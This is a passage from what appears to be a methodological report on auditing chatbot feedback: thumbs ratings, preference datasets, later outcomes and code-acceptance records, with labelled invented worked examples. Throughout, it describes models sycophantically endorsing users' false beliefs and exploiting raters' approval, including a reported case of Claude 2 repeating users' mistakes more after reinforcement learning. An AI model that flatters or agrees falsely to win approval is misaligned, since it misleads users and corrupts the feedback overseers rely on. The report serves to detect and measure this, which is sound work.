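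If they are right, this could explain part of the poor WildBench results. But they trained no models, so they have not shown that complaints improve a model when a better judge does the grading. The two papers also used different material. Before testing real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected only one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later wants it vegan, which left 48% of the complaints. They also removed all praise, so their results do not apply to the users who praised models for breaking the rules.

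Their success rates on real complaints also need caution because the software that judged the revisions mainly checked whether they addressed the user's complaint. A model that sycophantically gave in to a mistaken complaint could therefore be counted as having fixed the problem. The filter for personal wishes probably removed some mistaken complaints but can't have caught them all. The software's judgments agreed well with those of human checkers on the planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24).

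In an audit, written complaints are most useful for finding answers that may be wrong, which someone then checks against an independent standard. A thumbs-down without a comment provides less information. In the experiment with planted errors, telling the model only that something was wrong raised its success rate by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one, about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

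### Checks to run

The auditor first joins the ratings to a record of all conversations, including unrated ones, and then calculates the share of conversations rated for each task, language, conversation length and type of user, such as new or long-standing. If these shares differ a lot, the overall positivity rate mostly reflects the groups that rate often. Counting the ratings from each person is also useful, because a few enthusiasts can supply a large share. Ratings from the same person are not independent, so the margins of error should account for this.

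An audit needs separate rates for thumbs-up and thumbs-down, each measured per answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 8 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, so 80% of its ratings are positive. That share rises to 89% if the thumbs-down fall to 1 or if the thumbs-up double to 16. Fewer thumbs-down could mean that answers have improved or that unhappy users have left. A sudden doubling of thumbs-up looks more like a change in who is clicking.

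Plotting both rates by week helps show such changes. The auditor should ask the company for a dated list of changes to the rating button, its wording and position, and when the app asks for a rating. If a rate jumps on the day the button moved and the model stayed the same, the jump is not evidence about the model. If the company changed the button and the model on the same day, the auditor cannot separate the two effects from the ratings alone. Following people who rated in both periods can show whether new raters account for a trend, although the same people may also change their habits.

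Weighting can correct for differences in how often groups give ratings, if the logs record which group each user belongs to. Suppose beginners and experts each have half of all conversations, but beginners give 20% of the ratings. If 90% of beginners' ratings and 60% of experts' ratings are positive, the raw positivity rate is 66%. Weighting each group by its share of conversations raises the rate to 75%. The method fails for a group with no ratings, and it becomes unstable when a few ratings represent a large share of the traffic.

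Weighting also can't correct for selection within a group. If 80% of beginners and 80% of experts are satisfied, but dissatisfied users in both groups are three times as likely to rate, 57% of each group's ratings will be positive, and any weighted average will also be 57%. The auditor can still calculate how much selection would overturn a result. Suppose the positivity rate rises from 80% to 84% after a new release. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate before the release but only 2.3 times as likely afterwards, that change alone would produce the rise. A shift of that size seems quite possible after an app redesign, but less so if only the model changed.

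A company can do better by asking a random sample of users to rate a randomly chosen answer. If 60% of them reply and 80% of the replies are positive, the approval rate for the whole sample must lie between 48% and 88%, however the other 40% would have replied. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 1.6% to 99.6%.

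## Examining samples of preference data used in training

Reward models usually learn from preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers and a rater's choice between them. These records are easier to audit than thumbs ratings because both answers respond to the same user at the same point in a conversation. The auditor looks for pairs in which the rater chose the worse answer and tries to find out why.

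### Drawing and grading the sample

Auditors first draw a random sample to see which topics, languages and raters the file covers. Most of its pairs won't help measure sycophancy, because the user has stated no view or both answers treat it the same way. The useful pairs are those in which the user says something false, and one answer endorses it while the other corrects it. If these make up 10% of the file, a random sample of 200 pairs will contain only about 20. With so few, if the endorsing answers won about 58% of the time, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 80%.

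The auditor therefore oversamples informative pairs, using a language model to screen the whole file and drawing heavily from the pairs it flags. Some of the sample should still come from the rest of the file, so that the auditor can estimate how many informative pairs the screen missed.

Before anyone grades the pairs, the auditor hides which answer was chosen and shuffles the order, since a grader who knows which answer won may look for reasons to justify that choice. The graders check each answer against reliable sources and can mark a question as unsettled. Other people label features such as endorsement and praise, because someone who has just marked an answer wrong may be quicker to call it flattering. The auditor then reveals the original choices and counts how often answers with each feature won.

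Having several new raters choose between the same answers also helps, because single choices can be very noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from Meta's character chats, then trained reward models on the results. When they tested one type of reward model on a single annotator's choices, the best version was right 60% of the time, compared with 59% for an untrained one. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%.

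### An invented example

In a hypothetical file of 100,000 preference pairs, the screen flags 10,000 as pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false claim and the other corrects it. Graders check 200 of these and confirm them all. They also check 200 of the other 90,000 pairs and find none of this kind. The original raters chose the endorsing answer in 116 of the 200 confirmed pairs, or 58% (95% interval about 51% to 65%).

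Because the sample contains a larger share of flagged pairs than the file does, the auditor has to weight the results to describe the whole file. Each flagged pair in the sample represents 50 pairs in the file, and each unflagged pair represents 450. With these weights, the auditor estimates that raters rewarded a false endorsement in 5.8% of the file's pairs, with an interval of 5.1% to 6.5%. The unweighted figure, 116 of 400 pairs or 29%, would overstate the rate. The screen may also have missed some pairs, because finding none among the 200 unflagged pairs in the sample is compatible with up to about 1,350 among the 90,000 in the file.

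When the two competed, raters in this file rewarded false endorsement somewhat more often than correction. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points. With the values invented earlier for Shapira and colleagues' formula, that lead would raise agreement with false beliefs from 20% to about 22.6%. But this estimate assumes the reward model learns the lead exactly, even though the other 90% of the file also affects its scores.

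The 5.8% figure can overstate the problem on its own, because raters chose the correction in another 4.2% of the file. The sample also doesn't show why raters preferred the endorsing answers. They may not have known that the claims were false, or those answers may have been better in other ways. The sample doesn't show that any model has become more sycophantic, either.

Even the preference for endorsement is uncertain. The interval treats the 200 choices as independent, but one person may have made many of them. If 20 raters made 10 choices each, with a correlation of 0.1 between choices by the same person, the interval would widen to about 49% to 67%, which includes an even split.

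### Separating several features

Length is another possible explanation. Suppose the endorsing answer was longer in 150 of the 200 pairs and won 96 of those (64%). In the other 50, where it was shorter, it won 20 (40%). Raters appear to have preferred longer answers, which could account for much of the overall 58% win rate.

A regression can estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. For a pair of answers A and B, the usual form is

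P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₖφₖ).

Here φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i than B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. The regression estimates the weights αᵢ from the raters' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of feature differences in place of the difference in scores. If two answers differ only in feature i, the one with more of it wins with probability σ(αᵢ).

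In the example, the weight is 0.08 for endorsing the false claim and 0.49 for being longer. Between two answers of equal length, the one that endorses the false claim would win about 52% of the time, with an interval from 44% to 60%, so the data no longer show a clear preference for endorsement.

Holding length fixed isn't always right, though. Answers that endorse a false claim may be longer because they argue for it, in which case length is part of why raters prefer them. Adjusting for friendliness raises the same problem, since agreeing with someone is one way to sound friendly. Auditors should report the result with and without these adjustments.

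Features that correlate with quality can also mislead auditors. For example, correct answers may tend to sound more confident. If the graders make mistakes about correctness, the regression will attribute to confidence some of the approval that raters gave for correctness. Auditors can check for this by looking only at pairs in which both answers were graded correct or both were graded wrong, although grading mistakes will leave in some pairs with one correct and one wrong answer.

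### The 2023 analysis of Anthropic's data

Sharma and colleagues used this kind of regression in their 2023 study. Their 15,000 pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two answers. The researchers had Claude 2 suggest features, then merged similar ones to get 24 questions for GPT-4, such as which answer was funnier or better supported. Two of the questions were about which answer agreed better with the views the user had stated or implied. The regression could not reliably separate their effects, so the researchers reported them as one feature.

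The regression correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 71.3% of the pairs that were not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the readable features predicted the choices nearly as well. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs therefore gave an answer a mild advantage, though its effect was among the largest.

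To test how stable this result was, the researchers repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then repeated it with individual features hidden. In some runs, an assertive tone was a better predictor than matching the user's beliefs.

The same paper shows why an auditor can't infer a model's behaviour from the data alone. The reward model for Claude 2 had learned partly from these choices. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on arguments that users said they liked. The two tests used different models, and only the second involved training, so either difference could explain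 the conflicting results.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues had to choose their features in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead find features in the data with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text as a small number of active features from a large set. Their method distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those the raters express. For example, if the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the dataset can't show whether raters reward politeness.

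Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal. An earlier workshop paper on the same approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets. One of these concepts was whether an answer had several paragraphs under headers.

The method can also reveal preferences that auditors might not think to look for. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. Changing the labels and measuring the result provides stronger evidence than a regression alone.

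The 2026 audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues focused more narrowly on the preference for agreeable answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model then scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
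|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. It also won more often than it lost in all three datasets when two other models did the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite *ELEPHANT*, a 2026 paper that found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

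The overall gaps average over large differences. When a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, the gap in favour of agreement was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF the gap shrank from 12.5 points on low-stakes questions to 2.9 on high-stakes ones, while in Chatbot Arena it grew from 7.8 to 16.3. Part of the reason may be that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters were users of the site. The datasets also contain different kinds of claims. A result from one preference dataset is therefore a poor guide to another, and a company needs to audit its own.

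Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could learn to agree with users in general from a dataset where most users are right and raters reward agreement for good reasons. An audit of false claims alone would miss this. The researchers did not test the possibility, since they trained no models on the preference data.

### Routine monitoring at Meta

A company that retrains its models every few weeks can't have everything regraded each time, but it can count simple features automatically. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta did this for its AI characters. They define an "artifact feature" as anything software can compute from an answer and, if necessary, the conversation before it. The feature can be a yes-or-no test, such as whether the answer contains "I feel like", or a number, such as how many emojis the answer has.

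The team compared these features in chosen and rejected answers to find patterns that raters or the reward model might be favouring. It also compared them in the candidate answers that the reward model accepted or rejected for the next training set. Finally, it measured the features in the model's own answers after each training stage (fine-tuning on examples, direct training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning). A jump after one stage shows where to look for the cause.

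Small differences in these counts can matter. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 5% of chosen answers and 4% of rejected ones, across 10,000 pairs. If both answers contain it in 100 pairs, then only one answer contains it in 700 pairs, and the answer with the phrase was chosen in 400 of those, or 57%.

The monitoring found that the character models overused "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). The team wrote a program to remove or thin out such phrases in the fine-tuning examples and in the prompts for reinforcement learning, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Average answer length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens (words or parts of words), but the share of answers with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team then changed its annotation guidelines and mix of data, and emoji use fell.

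Engagement alone would not have given a clear warning about the emojis. People used the characters 18.2% more with version 11, and usage didn't fall until version 12, when it dropped by 2.9%. The report doesn't isolate the effect of emojis in either version.

Nie and colleagues do not publish the differences between chosen and rejected answers, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the raters favoured any feature. Emojis are also easier to count than flattery. The share of answers that a language model classified as positive in sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which the team describes as an improvement. An auditor would want to know how many of the more positive answers should have been critical.

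### Shared blind spots and missing pairs

Regrading helps only if the graders can spot errors that the original raters missed. Sharma and colleagues tested this ability with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They had not stated the misconception themselves, but they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had ranked a misconception as harder if Claude 2 thought it more likely to be true, so people and the model tended to do worse on the same claims. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

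If neither graders nor raters can recognise a falsehood, an audit will understate the problem. Suppose the file in the invented example contained another 2,000 informative pairs that the graders missed, and raters chose the endorsing answer in 80% of them. The true figures would be 62% of informative pairs and 7.4% of the file. Checking more unflagged pairs would not help, because the same graders would miss the falsehoods there too.

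The risk is probably greater when an AI judge made the original choices. As Wang and colleagues point out, the resulting reward inherits that judge's blind spots, and a closely related model may share them. Auditors should give graders access to sources, use experts for specialised topics, and include some answers with known errors to measure how many the graders catch.

Filtering before the audit can also distort the results. Meta's team filtered its preference pairs by differences in features such as length and emoji count, to stop the reward model from learning to favour them. An auditor who saw only the filtered file could wrongly conclude that raters don't care about length, and one who saw only the original might report a preference that was largely filtered out before training.

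Some teams keep only the pairs on which several raters agree. If three raters each independently had a 58% chance of choosing the endorsing answer in every informative pair, all three would agree on 27% of pairs and would choose the endorsing answer in 72% of those. The filter would therefore make a mild preference look strong. Selection can also change the mix of topics. When Nie and colleagues tried choosing training prompts by low average reward, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because the reward model gave lower scores in longer conversations.

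The auditor should ask for the original file, the file used in training and the rules that turned one into the other. The auditor can then sample the training file to see what the reward model could learn from, and the removed pairs to see what the filter changed. If the company has deleted the removed pairs, the auditor can describe only the preferences in the remaining pairs.

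## Linking user approval to what happened later

Graders who check a chatbot's answer soon after it was written can miss the same errors as the user. Some of those errors come to light later, when a patient doesn't recover or a student sits an exam. An auditor can match approvals to these later outcomes to find out whether the answers users liked also worked.

### Joining the records

The auditor starts with a table with a row for every answer, including unrated ones. Each row records the user's reaction, when they gave it, and what the logs contained about the task and the user beforehand. If the app lets people change a rating, the auditor needs the original. Someone who withdraws a thumbs-up after failing an exam is responding to the outcome, and counting the new rating would make users look better at spotting bad answers than they were.

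The outcome should be something the user couldn't see when they approved of the answer. A taxpayer who thanks a chatbot for help with a deduction doesn't yet know whether the tax office will allow it. The outcome should also depend on how good the answer was, not just on how the user feels about the chatbot. A renewed subscription comes later, but it is mostly another sign of approval.

The auditor then decides how long to track each answer. A short period misses slow failures, while a long one allows more time for other events to affect the result and for users to drop out of the records. The period should be the same for every answer. If it is 30 days and the records end on 30 June, the auditor should leave out answers given after 31 May, because they have had less time to fail. Otherwise a newly released model will look more reliable than the one it replaced.

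To match user ratings to later outcomes, the auditor needs an identifier that appears in both sets of records, such as a case number. One outcome often follows several answers, only some of which the user rated. The auditor can treat the whole task as a single unit or link the outcome to the last answer before the user acted, but should choose the rule before seeing the results.

The last step is to compare approved and unapproved answers to tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose answers to easy questions fail 10% of the time and answers to hard ones 50%, whether or not users approve of them. If 80% of the approved answers and 40% of the unapproved ones are to easy questions, approved answers fail 18% of the time and unapproved ones 34%. This gap comes entirely from difficulty, and approval does not predict success among equally difficult questions. The auditor should judge difficulty from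 the question alone, since a difficulty rating based on outcomes would hide the failures.

### Missing outcomes

The auditor never learns many of the outcomes. In the invented example below, users approved of 1,000 answers, and 300 of those later failed. The auditor traces 30% of the failures and 60% of the successes, perhaps because people whose plans went wrong stop using the product.

| Later result | Approved answers | Traced | Not traced |
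|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Succeeded | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **510** | **490** |

Of the 510 traced answers, 90 (17.6%) failed, although the true failure rate is 30%. An auditor who doesn't know the tracing rates can say only that the failure rate is between 9% (if every untraced answer succeeded) and 58% (if every untraced answer failed).

Comparing approved with unapproved answers can mislead the auditor even more. Suppose 1,000 unapproved answers also failed 30% of the time, but their users were already unhappy and reported failures as readily as successes, so the auditor traces 60% of each. The observed failure rate would be 30% for unapproved answers and 17.6% for approved ones. Approval would seem to predict success even though both groups failed equally often.

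The best remedy is to pick some of the untraced answers at random and try hard to find out what happened to them. In the example, a random 100 of the 490 would include about 43 failures. Applying that rate to all 490 gives about 210 failures, and adding the 90 traced ones brings the estimate back to 30%, plus or minus about 5 points. This works only if the auditor traces nearly all of the 100.

When researchers can't follow up with people who dropped out of a study, they sometimes use a statistical correction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them (37.1%) again about a year later. The study used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts for unmeasured differences that affect both returning and the outcome. The correction is most credible when something influences whether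 people return but has no effect of its own on their well-being, such as a randomly chosen number of reminders. The study also kept the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots and counted their use as zero. An auditor who follows only current users misses everyone who left, including those who left because the product didn't help them.

### Clinicians' ratings and patients' health

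A study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, collected both approval and later outcomes (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). It tested AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red warning when it detects a serious problem. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covers nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

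The clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's roughly 155,000 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. All 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave.

Physicians graded the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of visits had a follow-up response, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

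The clinicians' enthusiasm therefore seems at least partly justified, but the evidence is weaker for outcomes further removed from the click. Even the fall in errors may partly reflect better note-keeping, since the physicians saw only the records and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. When two OpenAI models graded the same kind of records, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law could explain this, because the clinicians had been writing notes for a language model to check. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

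The same study shows how a badly chosen outcome can mislead an auditor. Of the patients who got inappropriate medicines from a clinician, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. But they offer a plausible explanation, which is that patients who wanted medicine and got it were satisfied, whether or not they needed it. A company that counted "did not go elsewhere" as a success would reward needless prescriptions.

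Auditors without a randomised trial can still use Penda's "shadow mode", in which AI Consult ran silently for clinicians without the tool and logged the warnings it would have shown. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, which suggested that clinicians with the tool often missed or ignored its warnings. After Penda made the tool more reliable and coached the clinicians, the share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. The silent logs let Penda estimate how many of those problems clinicians would have fixed anyway. A company could similarly run a new model on past tasks with known outcomes, though it wouldn't learn how users would have reacted to the answers.

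### Personal advice and well-being

The outcomes of career or relationship advice are rarely recorded the way medical outcomes are, so researchers have to ask people what happened. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the 2,302 participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants completed a second survey two to three weeks later.

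By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. An auditor who asks users whether they followed advice therefore needs a comparison group, or the answers will make the advice look more influential than it was. Even so, people were willing to act on advice about serious problems. Among participants who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

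In Luettgau and colleagues' study, personal advice lowered well-being temporarily, but in the long run the advised group did no better or worse than the control group. An audit with too short a waiting period could have mistaken the dip for lasting harm. The study also varied whether the chatbot had access to a participant's personal details. Participants whose details it had were more likely to follow its advice (77.7% versus 73.6%) and reported higher well-being than those who got advice without that access.

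The trial randomised the conversations but not whether people followed the advice. Participants followed advice about health more often than advice about careers (73.0% versus 64.8%), so if health problems also clear up faster, people who followed the advice will look better off even if it did nothing. An auditor using observational data faces the same difficulty and should compare people with similar problems. The trial also provides little evidence about harmful advice, because the researchers' software blocked and replaced any message it flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice.

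People can also think highly of an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation of real money with a chatbot or another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. If an auditor found the same pattern in a company's logs, they could learn little about the advice from later outcomes, since people would have done much the same without it.

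### Practising with AI and taking the test without it

An exam is a better measure of outcomes than a survey because it doesn't depend on what students think of the chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied mathematics lessons at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the study as a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. One group practised with ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI.

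According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better on the test than those who had practised without AI. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

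Both chatbots would have looked successful if judged only by practice scores. A chatbot can raise those scores by supplying answers, so an auditor needs an outcome measured where the chatbot can't help. The trial isn't evidence of exploitation, though, because ChatGPT could produce this result without flattering anyone, and nothing suggests that training on user feedback caused it.

A school that has not run a trial could compare each student's test scores on topics they practised with AI and topics they practised without it. But students may use AI for the topics they find hardest, so the school would also need their scores from before they practised.

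### Whether users notice sycophantic help

Two experiments varied sycophancy directly and then measured both ratings and results. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, each participant did ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they got no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers analysed 10,022 conversations, none longer than about four minutes.

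Sixty-two percent of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments were supportive, and the choices were about as far apart as without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the choices further apart.

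A smaller gap doesn't always mean better decisions. On the tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors by less than the ordinary one, although the difference was not significant in every analysis. It also made people more certain of their choices, which is another reason not to use confidence as a measure of quality.

Participants didn't know which chatbot they had, and they rated the ordinary one only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale for usefulness and 0.03 higher for enjoyment. Differences this small are detectable in 10,000 conversations, but a company watching its average ratings could easily overlook them. The share of supportive arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did, so an audit that labels only compliments could also miss the more important behavior.

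*Invisible Saboteurs* reports that students did much worse with a more sycophantic chatbot. In the experiment, 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot tended to correct their misconceptions, and the more sycophantic one tended to endorse them. On average, the students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one. The 4.8% was not reliably different from no improvement.

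As mentioned earlier, most of the students couldn't tell the two chatbots' styles apart, and they rated both highly. Some attributed any difference to how they had worded their questions. On average, though, the students reported more improvement in their programs after using the less sycophantic chatbot. An auditor might therefore learn more by asking whether the program improved than by asking whether the chatbot was helpful.

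The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings. The less sycophantic chatbot also had an unusual advantage, because another model that knew the solutions had told it which of the student's beliefs were wrong. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with ordinary products.

The results may differ because of what the chatbots left out. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot still raised many arguments against the participant's leaning, while the sycophantic one in *Invisible Saboteurs* often kept novices working on the wrong problem. Both experiments measured outcomes within minutes, so they can't show harm that builds up over weeks.

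### Other reasons why approved answers fail

Good advice can turn out badly, as when a sensible investment loses money, so a single failure after a thumbs-up is almost no evidence that the answer was bad. The auditor should compare failure rates over many similar cases. Experts can also help by grading the advice without knowing the outcome, because people who know about a bad result tend to judge the decision behind it more harshly.

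With hard tasks, the auditor needs to know how often people fail without the AI. A 40% failure rate with the AI is worse than the baseline if people working alone fail 20% of the time, but better if they fail 60% of the time. A group without access to the AI is the best comparison. Records of similar tasks from before the product launched are a weaker substitute, since other things may have changed since then.

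Users may also never act on the advice. At Penda, an infant died after AI Consult had issued several red warnings, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The auditor shouldn't count that death as a failure of the advice. But the auditor also shouldn't discard cases where users ignored the advice, because people may be more willing to follow some kinds of advice than others. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. It is better to report the failure rate for all approved answers and separately for those that users acted on.

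Some users can't tell a good answer from a bad one, whatever its style. A beginner may approve of a wrong proof because it looks like a proof. To distinguish this from users rewarding agreement, the auditor can compare how well approval predicts later success when the answer agreed with the user and when it didn't. In the invented chatbot example from earlier, 43% of the old version's answers that agreed with the user were wrong, compared with 40% of those the user approved. Among answers that disagreed with the user, 33% were wrong, compared with 18% of the approved ones. Users in that example can often spot a bad answer, but they are much worse at it when the answer agrees with them.

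Bad luck alone wouldn't produce that pattern, because it should affect both kinds of answer equally. Differences between beginners and experts could produce it, so the auditor should repeat the comparison among people with similar experience. If the pattern remains, the feedback signal is probably exploitable.

To find out whether a model has exploited its raters, the auditor has to look at how the model's failures change over time. In the invented example, the new version gave more wrong answers that agreed with the user and fewer that disagreed. A model that had only become less capable would probably make more errors of both kinds. Exploitation would produce this shift towards errors that users approve of, but personalisation could produce it too.

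## Accepted code and its later rewrites, reverts and defects

Most software projects use Git, which stores every change as a commit with its author, its time and a short message. An auditor can often use this record to find out what happened to an accepted answer without asking anyone. Linking approval to later outcomes should therefore be easier for code than for medical or career advice. But researchers who have used these records to track AI-written code disagree about how long it lasts.

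### Approval and outcomes in the records

A developer can accept AI-written code at several points. A completion tool shows suggested code in grey as the developer types, and the developer presses tab to insert it. The developer may then keep, edit or delete it. Later, someone may merge it into the project's main version, usually through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review first. The editor logs the tab press and Git records the merge, so an auditor who wants both has to join two sets of records.

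One later outcome is churn, the share of new lines that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding them, often within two weeks. Churn is easy to count but hard to interpret, because developers also rewrite sound code to add a feature or match a style guide. Bug fixes and reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones, are better evidence that something was wrong. When developers fix a bug, the auditor can try to trace it to the commit that introduced it. Some defects are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use and which may stay hidden for years.

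### From pressing tab to keeping the code

Ansible Lightspeed, a tool from Red Hat and IBM, writes code in Ansible, a language for automating IT work. The user describes a task, and the tool suggests about six lines of code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) covers 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had used the tool on more than one day. These users accepted 40,938 of the suggestions (65.9%). The researchers then examined what users did next with each accepted suggestion.

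| What users did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every word | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half, but changed the module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

The researchers propose a stricter measure, strong acceptance. It counts a suggestion only if the user accepts it, doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it and leaves its critical parts unchanged. In Ansible, the critical part is the module name, which determines what the task does. The strong acceptance rate was 49.1%, so about a quarter of the initial acceptances didn't meet the stricter measure.

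A deleted suggestion was not necessarily a bad one. Sahoo and colleagues couldn't tell why users deleted so many. They suggest that some users accepted a suggestion just to read it properly, because grey text is hard to review, and that others were trying out different prompts. The rule about module names can also reject good code. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of those they shortened the full name, which the tool uses by design, often with little other change.

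Strong acceptance is a better record of what users wanted than a tab press, but it remains a form of approval. A suggestion that a user keeps word for word may still contain a bug.

A classroom experiment comes closer to testing whether people accept code that they should reject. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course a tool that suggested one line at a time, and up to an hour to complete a standard exercise. After pressing tab to accept a line, the average student left it alone 17.1 times, edited it straight away 17.7 times, and deleted it 0.6 times. Counting tab presses would therefore give about twice the number of lines that students initially left unchanged. Deletion was much rarer than with Ansible Lightspeed, perhaps because one line is easier to judge in advance than six.

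The tool also planted wrong suggestions, such as a line that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the planted ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some of this correlation is expected, because the planted lines count towards both rates and a student who accepts nearly everything will accept them too.

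However, a student's tab acceptance rate was almost uncorrelated with how many of the exercise's 26 tests their program passed at the end of the hour (r = −0.10). With 55 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest correlation. The students could also run the tests as they worked and fix mistakes when a test failed, so the result may not apply to untested code.

An acceptance rate can also rise even if the model that writes the code doesn't change. JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, trained a filter to predict which suggestions users would accept and to hide the rest. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that in live tests the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all typed characters that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, but the tests had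 so few users that chance could explain the fall.

Suppose users accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, and a filter then hides 40 of the 100, including 5 that users would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 42%, but users now accept 25 suggestions instead of 30. They may still prefer the filtered tool because it interrupts them less, and the JetBrains filter also hid code that would not compile. An auditor should ask for the number of suggestions generated, displayed and accepted.

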